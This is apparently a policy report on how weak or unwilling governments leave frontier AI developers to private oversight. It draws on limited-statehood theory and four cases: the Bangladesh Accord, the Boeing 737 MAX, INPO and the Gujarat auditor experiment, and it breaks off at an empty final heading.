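# Government capacity gaps and private oversight of frontier AI

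## What governments lack, and what research on weak states predicts

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build these models, which can write, program, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks for users. Some of their useful abilities are also dangerous. A model that finds flaws in software, for example, can help the owner repair them or an attacker exploit them. Someone has to test for such abilities, judge the results and decide whether to release the model. A public agency makes that decision for a new medicine, but frontier AI developers do much of this work themselves, and hired auditors, standards bodies and insurers do a growing part of the rest.

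Most governments lack the means to oversee frontier AI developers. Political scientists have studied a similar situation for about two decades, mostly in poor or war-torn countries, where companies and charities run clinics or pay for security because the state does not. They make a fairly definite prediction about when private actors will take on a public task, and for weak states it is gloomy. How much of this prediction applies to AI depends on whether a government is unable to oversee the developers or has chosen not to.

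### Five parts of regulatory capacity

Regulatory capacity is a government's ability to make, check and enforce rules in a field. The simplest way to measure it is to add up resources: legal authority, money, soldiers and staff. *Governance with/out Government* (Börzel 2010) reviews this approach and adds that ministries may be unable to pool their resources, and that groups with the power to block a decision may stop even a well-resourced government from acting at all. Because a government can be strong in one part of capacity and have almost none of another, it helps to separate five parts for frontier AI: legal power, access to information, expertise, money and computing power, and independence.

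Legal power is the ability to compel. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) examines the voluntary commitments that developers made to the White House in July 2023 and at the AI summit in Seoul. It also examines the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are each developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Under these commitments, no outside institution can make a developer change, delay or withdraw a release. The paper credits these developers with building more safety infrastructure than any law required. The gap it identifies is therefore a lack of outside power to compel developers, which would remain even if they all worked hard on safety.

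*Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum* (Kim, 2026) compares what governments know about AI with what they knew about the early internet. The US Defense Department's research agency set the agenda for ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew. Federal agencies defined the protocols and publicly funded universities built the technical base, so the institutions that later had to set standards already knew the technology from working on it. By contrast, private firms built the large AI models with private capital. Kim cites the Stanford AI Index, which found that nearly 90 percent of the notable models of 2024 came from industry. A government therefore learns what a new model can do mostly when the developer chooses to tell it. Kim adds that developers do not fully understand their models either, and discover new abilities by building larger systems and watching what emerges.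 Even full access to a developer's files would therefore give a government only part of the information it lacks.

A regulator who receives a developer's test report can read the conclusion, but needs specialists to judge whether the test was hard enough to reveal the danger. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which borrows its design from financial regulation, recommends machine-learning staff inside the regulator for this reason. Regulators also need money and computing power, because testing a large model means running it many times. By Kim's account, a few technology firms had gained the data, the talent and eventually the computing power by the time the commercial race began. Government testers work from public budgets, including CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026.

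Independence is the hardest part of oversight capacity to buy. An overseer is captured when it serves the interests of those it oversees. According to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a concentrated industry usually achieves this by lobbying, hiring former regulators and shaping the wording of rules. The paper's remedies include waiting periods before officials may join a developer and the disclosure of private meetings. It also names two dangers that any case for a stronger regulator has to address. The regulator can itself become a threat, and heavy compliance costs can protect the largest developers, because only they can afford to comply.

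Strengthening one of these parts can strengthen or weaken another. A legal duty to disclose can give a government information that it could not buy. A government can pay for expertise, but most people with the right expertise work for the developers or hope to, so hiring them puts its independence at risk.

### Limited statehood

Research on weak states similarly breaks statehood into parts. *External Actors, State-Building, and Service Provision in Areas of Limited Statehood* (Krasner and Risse, 2014) defines statehood as the monopoly over the legitimate use of force together with the ability to make, implement and enforce rules. An area of limited statehood is a part of a country, or a field of policy, where the central government lacks one or both. There are many degrees between limited and consolidated statehood, and the paper rejects the everyday division of states into those that work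 and those that have failed.

The definition leaves out whether a state benefits its citizens. *Limited Statehood Does Not Equal Civil War* (Risse and Stollenwerk 2018) gives the example of Nazi Germany, a consolidated state that provided no security to Jews, homosexuals and others. Separating a state's ability from its results lets researchers ask how much statehood a public service needs. Risse and Stollenwerk also point out that limited statehood is the normal condition. In 2007 about 85 percent of countries showed some degree of it, and only a small fraction of the areas with limited statehood saw civil war.

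The clause about fields of policy is the useful part for AI. Krasner and Risse cite territorial gaps in the Brazilian Amazon and north-eastern Kenya, but also Greece, a recognised and fairly prosperous state that had trouble collecting taxes. Risse (2012), in *Governance Configurations in Areas of Limited Statehood*, adds that the gap may affect only part of the population or be temporary. So a government can police its streets and run its schools but be unable to enforce a rule about frontier models, and most countries roughly fit this description. Their citizens use models whose builders, computers and internal records are abroad. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that the developers' voluntary commitments contain no limits tied to any jurisdiction, although the models operate worldwide.

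The strength of a state does not fully determine which public goods its people receive. Krasner and Risse report a comparison of countries' scores on a statehood index with their supply of public goods, such as health care and infrastructure. Countries scoring 0.9 or more supply most goods, and those scoring 0.4 or less supply only a few. Between those scores, supply varies enormously, and neither democracy nor national income explains the variation. Something other than state strength must account for it, and much of the later theory is about what that might be.

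### The shadow of hierarchy

The central idea is the "shadow of hierarchy", a credible threat that the state will impose rules if private actors do not act. In *Governance without a state*, Börzel and Risse (2010) ask how much state private governance needs to work, and Börzel's working paper of the same year gives the full reasoning.

When several companies cause a harm that a common rule would reduce, most will not adopt the rule if left alone, because negotiating it takes time, following it costs money, and no public mandate requires them to do either. A threat of legislation can give them a financial reason to act. As an invented example, suppose a voluntary scheme would cost a company 10 million dollars a year, and a law that might otherwise pass would cost it 40 million. If joining the scheme prevents the law, joining is worthwhile when the company thinks the law has more than a one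 in four chance of passing, which is the ratio of the two costs. If the chance is one in ten, the company's shareholders should expect to lose money by joining, even if its chief executive supports the scheme's aims.

The threat still matters after the companies have signed, because each would like the others to follow the rule while it quietly avoids the expense, and a business association can rarely punish its own members. Cheating is riskier when a state backs the agreement, and if the state also reviews it, the companies will find it harder to settle on a rule that suits only themselves.

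Governments face the opposite incentives. Börzel assumes that they want to solve problems but also to keep their freedom of action, which partnerships with companies reduce. A strong government has little reason to share control because it can legislate, while a weak one needs the help but has reason to fear capture by richer and better-informed partners. As the state gets stronger, companies therefore become more willing to cooperate and the state becomes less willing. Börzel concludes that private governance needs a moderate threat of legislation, strong enough to make companies cooperate but not so strong that the government chooses to act alone.

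This creates a dilemma, because people need private governance more when the state is weaker, but it is then less likely to appear or to work. It flourishes in liberal democracies, where the need for it is lowest.

Börzel expects a weak state that delegates anyway to face three problems. It may lack the knowledge to tell which policy serves the public. It may be unable to resist partners who want a rule weakened. And if the arrangement fails, it cannot take the task back, because it delegated the task for lack of the ability to perform it. The last problem seems the most important for AI, because a ministry that has never tested a model cannot take over testing as soon as its contractor fails.

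The dilemma is quite well supported as logic, but less so as an empirical law. Börzel calls it an open empirical question and suspects that the literature drew too heavily on rich democracies. Studies of countries in transition did find little private governance there. They also found what Börzel calls double weakness, meaning that where the state was weak, business and civil society were usually weak too. Frontier AI differs from these cases because its developers have plenty of money, staff and organisation. The remaining problem is that a poorly informed government must deal with very capable companies, and the fear of capture applies more strongly here than in most of the countries Börzel had in mind.

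### What can stand in for the threat

Companies sometimes provide public goods even where no government could force them to. Börzel and Risse call the pressures that lead companies to do this "functional equivalents" of the shadow of hierarchy, which is the threat that a government will impose rules if companies don't act. Börzel's paper describes four of these pressures.

Companies sometimes provide public services because the state does not. Multinationals in South Africa paid for HIV prevention and treatment because their factories needed healthy workers and the public system was not going to help. Krasner and Risse cite the carmaker Daimler, which began a large programme there in 2000 for its workers, their families and local communities. Börzel notes that such programmes tend to start as a benefit for employees and their families, and expand only under social pressure. A similar limit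 probably holds for AI. A developer has strong reasons of its own to stop thieves from copying its model, but weaker ones to prevent harm to strangers.

Foreign governments can supply the threat that the local government cannot. In the development literature, this usually means a rich country holding its own companies to account for what they do in a poor one. With frontier AI, the pressure often has to come from outside the companies' home country. Many of the leading developers are American, so if the US government makes no rules, that pressure has to come from the places where they sell, above all the European Union.

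Some companies lose business when their reputations suffer. Campaigners can shame a firm with a well-known brand when its customers care about the issue, and firms that already meet a high standard may lobby to make it compulsory because that keeps competitors out. Both pressures depend on buyers who can tell good conduct from bad. Customers can compare the price and speed of two AI models in an afternoon, but they have no comparable way to judge the risk that either model will help someone build a weapon.

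Social norms also put pressure on companies, through their peers and the communities where they operate. South African mining companies pressured one another because a scandal at one could lower the share prices of all. In the Niger Delta, communities harmed by Shell's oil production worked with international campaigners, and the company adopted the language of corporate responsibility, though observers still disputed whether it complied in practice. The closest equivalent in AI is probably the opinion of other researchers and of a developer's own staff.

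Two years later, Börzel (2012) tempered these hopes somewhat in *How Much Statehood Does It Take*, arguing that each substitute depends on a consolidated state somewhere, though it may be far away. Markets need regulation to function. Consumer pressure comes mainly from countries with working governments, and local protest works best when a court, a foreign government or an international body takes it up.

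The same paper argues that companies are more willing to reduce the damage from their own products than to provide a public good, which costs more and which they do not regard as their job. At best, they help a government build the capacity to provide it. This distinction fits frontier AI closely. It predicts that developers will test their own models and may lend a public testing centre access and staff, but will not on their own initiative pay for a strong, independent inspectorate covering the whole industry.

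### When private provision succeeds

Incentives explain why a private actor takes on a task, while Krasner and Risse ask what makes the effort succeed. They compare case studies of foreign governments, charities and companies at work in weak states, and find that success depends on legitimacy, the complexity of the task, and the design of the institution. They offer these conditions as a summary of the cases and not as a tested theory.

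Krasner and Risse call an arrangement legitimate when the people concerned accept it as appropriate. Following the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, they distinguish input legitimacy, which comes from giving those affected a say in the rules or in who makes them, from output legitimacy, which comes from rules that solve the problem. They argue that an arrangement needs legitimacy to succeed. In their South African case, President Thabo Mbeki's government could discredit the companies' health programmes while it rejected the prevailing account of AIDS, and the programmes succeeded only once the government endorsed them. Contractual arrangements usually do better than imposed ones because the parties have agreed to the terms.

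That last finding should be applied to AI with care. When a developer contracts with an auditor, only those two parties consent. The people the model might harm do not, so the contract gives the audit no input legitimacy with them. Their acceptance has to come from the audit's results, which are hard to see because a successful audit prevents an accident.

Complexity depends on how many separate interventions a task requires and how many organisations have to coordinate. Smallpox vaccination takes one intervention by one organisation, and outsiders have managed it almost everywhere. Tuberculosis treatment takes months of medicine, but a single provider can supply it, and programmes worked even in central Somalia. AIDS treatment is more demanding still, and was possible only in Somaliland, the northern region with something like a functioning state.

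When a task is complex, institutional design determines the outcome. Krasner and Risse look for adequate funding, precise obligations, monitoring (preferably by independent authorities) and enough flexibility to suit local conditions. The Regional Assistance Mission to Solomon Islands, which took over policing, courts and public finance after 2003, is one of their few examples of wholesale state-building that worked. It had a formal agreement with the government and about one billion Australian dollars over six years.

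Running one test on one model is near the simple end of this scale, while overseeing frontier AI is near the complex end, because every new version needs new tests and developers, testers, cloud companies and several governments each hold only some of the relevant information. According to the theory, such a task needs a well-funded arrangement with binding terms. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* finds nearly the reverse. Among the governance arrangements it compares, the voluntary commitments of frontier developers combine the largest capability gap with the weakest institutional design.

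### Companies, NGOs and go-betweens

A second body of research covers private rules for global business in forestry, fishing, clothing and carbon markets. Private regulation is common in these areas, so the main question is who controls it. In *Strengthening international regulation through transnational new governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2009) place each scheme inside a "governance triangle" whose corners are states, firms and non-governmental organisations (NGOs). In *International regulation without international government*, Abbott and Snidal (2010) divide the triangle into seven zones. One type of actor dominates at each corner, two share control along each side, and all three play a substantial part in the middle.

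The triangle covers standards that each firm would gain by breaking while the others comply. A standard for the shape of a plug is different because every manufacturer wants to fit the common socket, so no one has to police it. AI safety testing looks like the first kind whenever it delays a release, since a developer that skips the test reaches customers first.

The actors involved in a scheme affect how strict it is. Abbott (2012), in *Engaging the public and the private in global sustainability governance*, finds that business brings money, expertise and authority over its own managers, but typically writes less demanding standards than NGOs or governments do. NGOs are independent and set higher standards, but they have less money, have an unclear claim to represent anyone, and have difficulty persuading firms to join. Business also has what Abbott describes as the power to go it alone.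 An industry can pre-empt a stricter scheme by setting up a moderate one early, while a scheme that tries to do without the industry will struggle to get started.

Governance of frontier AI falls mostly on the business side of the triangle. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives four examples of self-regulation: the Frontier Model Forum (an association of developers), company safety frameworks, the 2023 White House commitments, and voluntary use of a US government guide to managing AI risk. It concludes that such measures set minimum standards that bind only the companies that sign up to them. It also argues that when the regulated companies alone write the standards, they cannot also be the independent authority whose certification outsiders would trust. Even a perfectly conscientious industry would therefore need someone else to vouch for it.

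Outsiders can do some checking without anyone's permission. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 indicators each, using what the companies had made public by the end of 2024. This method can show that a company published no evidence of keeping a promise, but not whether it kept the promise in private. Finding that out requires access that only the developer can give or the law can compel.

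Abbott and Snidal ask governments and international organisations to "orchestrate" private schemes by convening, supporting and steering the better ones, and they argue that too little of this happens. Orchestration suits a government short of staff, but Abbott and Snidal acknowledge that it has limits. Official endorsement does not give a scheme abilities it lacks. The Global Reporting Initiative, for instance, publishes standards for company reports on sustainability but does little monitoring or enforcement, and the backing of a United Nations agency did not change that.

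Much private oversight consists of checking compliance with rules that someone else made. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott and Levi-Faur, 2017) proposes a model with three parties: a regulator that makes the rule, a target that must follow it, and an intermediary that interprets the rule, monitors compliance or helps to enforce it. Regulators use intermediaries when they lack field staff, expertise, independence or public trust. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has too few inspectors for imported food, so it uses private auditors accredited by other independent bodies. In AI, a firm that a developer hires to test its model is an intermediary. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) assigns the same role to cloud companies, which stand between governments and the developers who rent their computing power.

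Adding a third party creates more ways for capture to happen. The target may dominate the regulator, as in the classic account. It may instead dominate the intermediary, which is easiest when the target pays the intermediary and can switch to a more accommodating competitor. The intermediary may come to lead a regulator that knows less than it does, and press for rules that suit its own business. Inspection firms, for example, prefer rules they can check from documents, because this is cheaper than visiting the site. Or a regulator may control the intermediary and use it to appear to be acting. Abbott and Levi-Faur recall the 2012 factory fire in Karachi, which came shortly after accredited private auditors had certified the building. An intermediary can also protect against capture by exposing misconduct by the regulator or the target. *Enriching the RIT framework*, a companion article by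 Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, stresses how much depends on who selects the intermediary and how.

### Unable or unwilling

This research is hard to apply to AI in the United States. Börzel and Risse's dilemma concerns governments that could not impose a rule if they tried. Risse writes that in the modern Western state the shadow of hierarchy (the threat that the state will impose rules itself) is "never in doubt", even after decades of privatisation. Börzel likewise treats delegation in Western countries as primarily a political choice. On this reading, the United States has left frontier AI to private overseers by choice, and the theory of weak states explains little about that decision.

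Considerable evidence supports that reading. The federal government can tax, prosecute and demand documents, and it can put heavy pressure on a single developer, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic over the military use of the company's models. A regulator also does not need to match the industry it regulates. Kim recalls that when genetically modified crops arrived in the 1990s, governments set rules for which organisms could enter the food supply, how to assess the risks, and who had to demonstrate safety before release, without building rival laboratories. When the developer bears the burden of proof, a government can use legal power to make up for the information it lacks, and a legislature can create that power by vote.

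Kim nevertheless regards the AI gap as structural, because governing requires something with a direction that one can steer, and neither the state nor the developers know what AI will become. In the same essay, Kim asks governments to set conditions for the use of AI in public services and critical infrastructure, and does not argue that rules are impossible, which would go too far. The argument works better as a warning about burdens of proof. A regulator can tell a developer to demonstrate safety, but somebody still has to decide what would count as a demonstration, and that takes expertise when a system's abilities surprise its makers.

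Whether a government is unwilling or unable to act varies with the part of capacity in question. In the United States, legal power and money depend mainly on political will, since Congress could grant both. Expertise and inside information take years to build even after a government decides to pay for them. A state that stays unwilling for long enough becomes unable, because its specialists work elsewhere and its officials have never run a test. Most other countries are unable from the start.

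If governments are able to regulate but lack the will, the half of the theory about companies still applies. Börzel's 2012 paper defines the shadow of hierarchy as a credible threat, and a threat is credible only if the state is able to carry it out and intends to. A company will judge a costly law equally unlikely whether the state cannot legislate or will not. The theory therefore predicts that, without a credible threat, companies will make commitments that cost little and abandon them when they begin to cost more.

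The prediction about governments changes when a state is unwilling rather than weak. A weak state hesitates to delegate because it fears capture. An unwilling state may delegate gladly because a private overseer lets it appear active while doing little, a misuse of intermediaries that Abbott and Levi-Faur describe. But an accident or an election can revive the threat of legislation within weeks, and a company that plans several years ahead will allow for this even when no bill is moving. This gives a rough way to distinguish the two conditions. If a state lacks only will, private commitments should tighten when legislation looks likely and loosen when it fails. If it lacks ability, companies have reason to discount even likely legislation, because nobody could enforce it.

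Unable and unwilling governments also need different remedies. An unable government needs staff, computers and access, but giving these to an unwilling one produces a better-equipped agency with no instructions to act. Building capacity also carries risks, since a government able to halt the release of a model can do so for bad reasons. Börzel warns that strengthening a state that lacks courts and democratic checks tends to produce bad government, and Risse and Stollenwerk describe police forces that used new capacity against the people they were supposed to protect.

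### Four questions for every case

The research suggests four questions to ask any private overseer of frontier AI. The first is who authorised it, which could be a legislature, an agency, an industry association or the developer itself. The answer shows whether the people affected had any say, directly or through someone they elected, and who can withdraw the authority.

The second is whether the oversight works, meaning whether it finds dangerous models and changes what developers do with them. A published framework, a signed commitment or a completed audit doesn't show this. The Karachi factory, for example, was approved after an audit. Better evidence would be a release that a developer delayed or changed because of a tester's findings, or a record of whether the tester caught a known failure that it should have caught.

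The third question is who can see the overseer's work and contest it. Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Börzel considers this the main difference between public and private actors, because officials, even when they serve the public badly, have to justify their conduct to it and can lose their posts or face a court. A private overseer answers to whoever its contract or charter names. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates the developers' voluntary commitments as failing on accountability, because the people affected cannot challenge a decision to release a model and the developers can revise the commitments on their own.

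A private overseer may fail by missing a danger, going bankrupt, falling under a developer's control or ceasing to operate. A government with capacity in reserve can then step in, appoint a replacement or impose a rule, but one without it will probably keep the failed overseer because it has no other.

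## Four earlier cases of private safety oversight

Private overseers have checked garment factories, aircraft, nuclear plants and chemical works, in some cases for decades. The governments involved ranged from weak to very strong, so the cases are a fair test of the theory. The theory fits some of them, but the worst failure happened in the United States, under one of the world's most experienced safety regulators.

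### Brands and unions in Bangladesh

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than a thousand people, most of them garment workers. Western brands had monitored their Bangladeshi suppliers for years. The Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group, says the companies controlled this monitoring, excluded workers from it and made no binding commitments. Unions and campaigners had already drafted a stricter agreement with help from the clothing company Gap, but Gap announced in October 2012 that it would keep its own scheme.

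The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) came three weeks after the collapse. It was a five-year contract between clothing companies and trade unions, including the global federations IndustriALL and UNI. Neither the factories nor the government signed it. A steering committee ran the programme, with up to three seats each for the companies and the unions, and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. The chair's vote broke ties.

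Unlike earlier codes of conduct, the Accord let signatories enforce its terms. If a retailer refused to drop a supplier that would not install fire doors, a union could petition the committee, which had 21 days to decide by majority vote. Either party could then appeal to binding arbitration, and a court in the retailer's home country could enforce the award. Individual workers could not bring a case themselves because they were not parties to the contract. They could complain in confidence to the programme's safety inspector, but they depended on the unions for enforcement.

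The inspector could not also work for a company, union or factory. The committee appointed the inspector but could not interfere with the timing of inspections or the publication of reports, unless it had clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence. Factory managers, worker representatives and the brands received each report within two weeks of the visit, and the public received it within six. The inspector also had to name factories that were slow to make repairs. A brand could submit the results of its own inspections, but the programme's staff still had to visit every factory at least once.

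Each company sorted its suppliers into three tiers. Factories that together made at least 30 percent of its Bangladeshi output received full inspections, repairs and fire training. Inspections and repairs had to cover factories making at least 65 percent of that output. The rest, mostly factories with occasional orders, received a limited first inspection, and any found to be high-risk then received stricter treatment.

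A factory owner who fears losing orders has a reason to hide a cracked pillar. The contract addressed this by requiring brands to agree prices that made repairs affordable, or to help in another way, such as with loans. Brands also had to keep their orders at the previous year's level or higher for two years, as long as the business was viable and the factory met their terms. They had to require factories to keep paying workers during closures for repairs, for up to six months. An owner who still refused to cooperate would receive a warning and then lose the customer. The brands paid for the inspectors in proportion to the volume they bought, up to $500,000 a year each.

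None of this relied on a threat from the Bangladeshi state. The courts that could enforce an award were mostly in Europe and North America, which fits Börzel's claim that substitutes for a strong government usually depend on a strong government somewhere else. The contract also required the programme to publish a list of suppliers, the inspection reports and quarterly figures on repairs. Those records, rather than the contract's terms, can be used to find out how many buildings became safer.

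The weakest part of the design was how it arranged for the inspector's work to end. The inspector was supposed to help the labour ministry improve its own inspections, but the contract ran for a fixed five years whether or not the ministry was ready, and it named no successor. In 2020 the work passed to another private body, the RMG Sustainability Council, rather than to the ministry. Factory owners sit on the council alongside the brands and unions.

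### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every American airliner. For more than fifty years it has let manufacturers' engineers do part of the checking, because its staff is limited and those engineers know the aircraft. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces how this arrangement changed in the years before two 737 MAXs crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people on board.

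Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, known as designees, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 the FAA set up a programme that let large manufacturers appoint and manage designees themselves, partly to spare its own specialists enquiries. Boeing had about 1,500 designees. They acted for the FAA, but Boeing paid them, and they dealt with the agency's specialists through Boeing managers. One engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that designees used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check had gone.

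The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 employees. Only 24 were engineers, six of them senior, so there were more than 60 Boeing designees for each engineer in the office. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

The tasks the FAA handed over included reviewing MCAS, new software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. The software acted on a reading from a single sensor on the outside of the fuselage, and in both crashes that sensor was faulty.

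Boeing redesigned MCAS in March 2016 and gave it more control over the aircraft, but did not update the certification plans or notify the oversight office, which found out after the first crash. FAA test pilots in Seattle knew, because the redesign affected their flights, but they did not tell other parts of the agency. A third FAA group, which set pilot training requirements, let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual without knowing that the system had become more powerful.

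Boeing's designees also had information that the FAA lacked. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Several designees knew about this test, but none told the FAA, because no rule required them to. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the designees who replied perceived possible undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

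Democratic staff wrote the House account in harsh language, but the Department of Transportation OIG, the department's internal watchdog, reached similar conclusions. It found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that Boeing's designees lacked adequate independence. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, so a regulator that checked only for compliance with the procedure would have found little wrong.

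Delegation also has a better record than the MAX alone suggests. The rate of passenger deaths in American commercial aviation fell 95 percent over twenty years, and the FAA delegated work throughout. The House staff think this success made both the agency and Boeing complacent. Their evidence suggests that the problem was less delegation itself than how much the FAA had delegated and how little it could still check.

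FAA managers sometimes overruled their own experts, so more information would not have been enough. A former FAA engineer testified that a colleague had proposed a steel container for the lithium batteries on an earlier Boeing aircraft, the 787. Managers did not support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's designees, who approved the batteries without the container. The FAA grounded the fleet after two battery incidents in January 2013 and later required a steel container.

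Congress had encouraged delegation, and as late as 2018 it told the FAA to make full use of it. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) describes how Congress reversed course with a law passed in December 2020. Manufacturers of large aircraft must now disclose safety-critical details of a design, including anything new they discover later, and face fines of up to $1 million for each violation. The FAA vets every designee a manufacturer nominates, and putting undue pressure on a designee is illegal. The FAA may not delegate a system's safety assessment until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. The law also authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep technical staff, and banned bonuses for FAA employees who meet certification deadlines.

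The FAA could also take back delegated work, at least for aircraft coming off the production line. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing the certificate that each finished MAX needs before it can fly, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In August 2023, FAA officials who oversaw Boeing asked their superiors to return this task to the company, according to a document from the Senate Commerce Committee. Five months later, an Alaska Airlines MAX had an accident in mid-air, and four critical bolts were found to be missing. The FAA then capped MAX production at 38 a month, according to Walsh in *FAA Extends Boeing’s Delegated Inspection Program Amid Safety Improvements*.

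From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) found comparable production quality in both sets over eight months, and let Boeing resume issuing certificates for all MAX and 787 aircraft on 20 July 2026. Comparing the two sets was a sensible test, but a fairly easy one to pass, since anyone could tell who was issuing certificates each week. It also covered only whether Boeing builds each aircraft to the approved design, while in the MAX crashes the approved design was itself dangerous.

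### Nuclear utilities that inspect each other

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A panel appointed by President Carter recommended a new industry body (Claims Journal, 2010), and American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to oversee their own industry.

INPO assesses each American plant every two years. Its evaluators, including experienced people from other utilities, visit the site and judge how well the staff run it. The aim is excellence, not compliance with regulations, according to slides from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The industry helps develop the standards, but INPO makes the final decision. If a plant does badly, INPO can take the matter to the company's board, and its pressure can lead to new management or a shutdown. Some members resisted in the first five years. A review by senior executives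 then gave INPO more authority.

Companies rarely give a trade body this much power over themselves. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, says the utilities did so because they recognized that each one's actions affected all the others. After Three Mile Island, even careful operators had reason to fear another accident at someone else's plant, because it could turn the public and the government against every plant.

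Insurance also gives the plants a financial interest in one another's conduct. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, they in effect insure one another. A plant's INPO rating affects its insurance. Devanney, a blogger and fierce critic of the NRC, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, which would make membership effectively mandatory.

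It is much harder to say how much safer INPO made the plants. An industry witness told the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works (2009) that radiation from commercial plants had not injured any member of the public in more than fifty years. But INPO had existed for only thirty of those years, and the claim also covers the Three Mile Island accident, so it cannot show how much INPO improved safety.

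People also disagree about whether INPO would work without a strong public regulator. Devanney credits the shared liability and thinks INPO's inspectors are far better than the government's. Bill Reilly, who co-chaired the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, considered a similar body for offshore drilling and insisted that it would have to supplement strong federal regulation. We can't settle this from the American record, because INPO and the NRC oversaw the same plants at the same time. Reilly's position seems safer to copy, because a utility that ignored INPO still needed a federal licence. Without that requirement, an industry would have to rely on insurers and peer pressure alone.

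INPO keeps its reports confidential. This probably makes managers more candid with its evaluators, but it also prevents people who live near a plant from reading or challenging the assessment. The Accord, by contrast, published every inspection report.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Each of these three histories involves too many factors to isolate what made the difference. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues could better isolate causes in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) because they ran an experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

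Since 1996 Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the plant and the regulator. The scheme had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to recertify every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors could lose the right to work for filing false reports, and plants that filed no report risked closure and the loss of their water and electricity.

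Yet regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Control plants that reported a payment paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than a proper audit cost at most plants, so some auditors probably sold reports without taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and ran for two years. Half the plants, picked at random, moved to a new system with four changes:

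- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency revisited a random sample of plants without warning, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20 percent chance of such a back-check.
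- In the second year, auditors' pay depended partly on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

Even a 20 percent chance of a check makes repeated falsification risky. An auditor who falsified ten readings, each checked independently at that rate, would have only about an 11 percent chance of escaping every check (0.8^10).

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent, less likely to make such a false report. Six months after the last audit, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, and that the dirtiest plants had cut the most. Duflo and colleagues connect the larger cuts at the dirtiest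 plants to the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants where the new rules applied. This largely rules out the possibility that the new system just attracted better auditors. It also suggests that training or screening auditors would have achieved much less than changing who hired and paid them. The old system's rotation rule, a measure that reformers of financial auditing often propose, had not kept auditors honest.

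The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some weaker, non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped on its own. They also warn that the results may not carry over to other industries or countries. Better audits worked because the Gujarat regulator had the power to act on them, and it did close and fine plants when it had evidence of violations.

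### What separated success from failure

Private oversight can work when industry funds it. Clothing companies paid for the Accord's inspectors, and utilities pay for INPO. Oversight is compromised when the company under inspection can reward or punish its own inspector. A Gujarat plant could hire a more lenient auditor the next year, and Boeing set its designees' salaries. Under the Accord, many companies paid according to a fixed formula, and the factories had no say in who inspected them. A law that required AI audits but let each developer pick and pay its auditor would repeat the arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat.

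Someone with the necessary skill also has to check the private checkers' work. Gujarat's back-checks did this cheaply by repeating one measurement in five. The FAA had the legal right to re-examine anything Boeing's designees approved, but it had too few experienced engineers to do so and no longer knew which questions to ask. This is the clearest evidence in the four cases that a capable state can lose capacity by delegating.

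Inspectors must be required to report safety problems to someone who can act on them. The Accord's inspector had to report a severe danger immediately and publish everything else within weeks. Boeing's designees had no duty to pass on the simulator result, and after the crashes Congress required disclosure from the manufacturer. Whoever receives the report must also be able to impose a penalty that the inspected company takes seriously, such as closure or the loss of a customer or licence.

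The evidence for these features is uneven. Only the Gujarat case includes an experiment, and the argument for a duty to disclose rests mainly on one disaster.

### Where frontier AI differs

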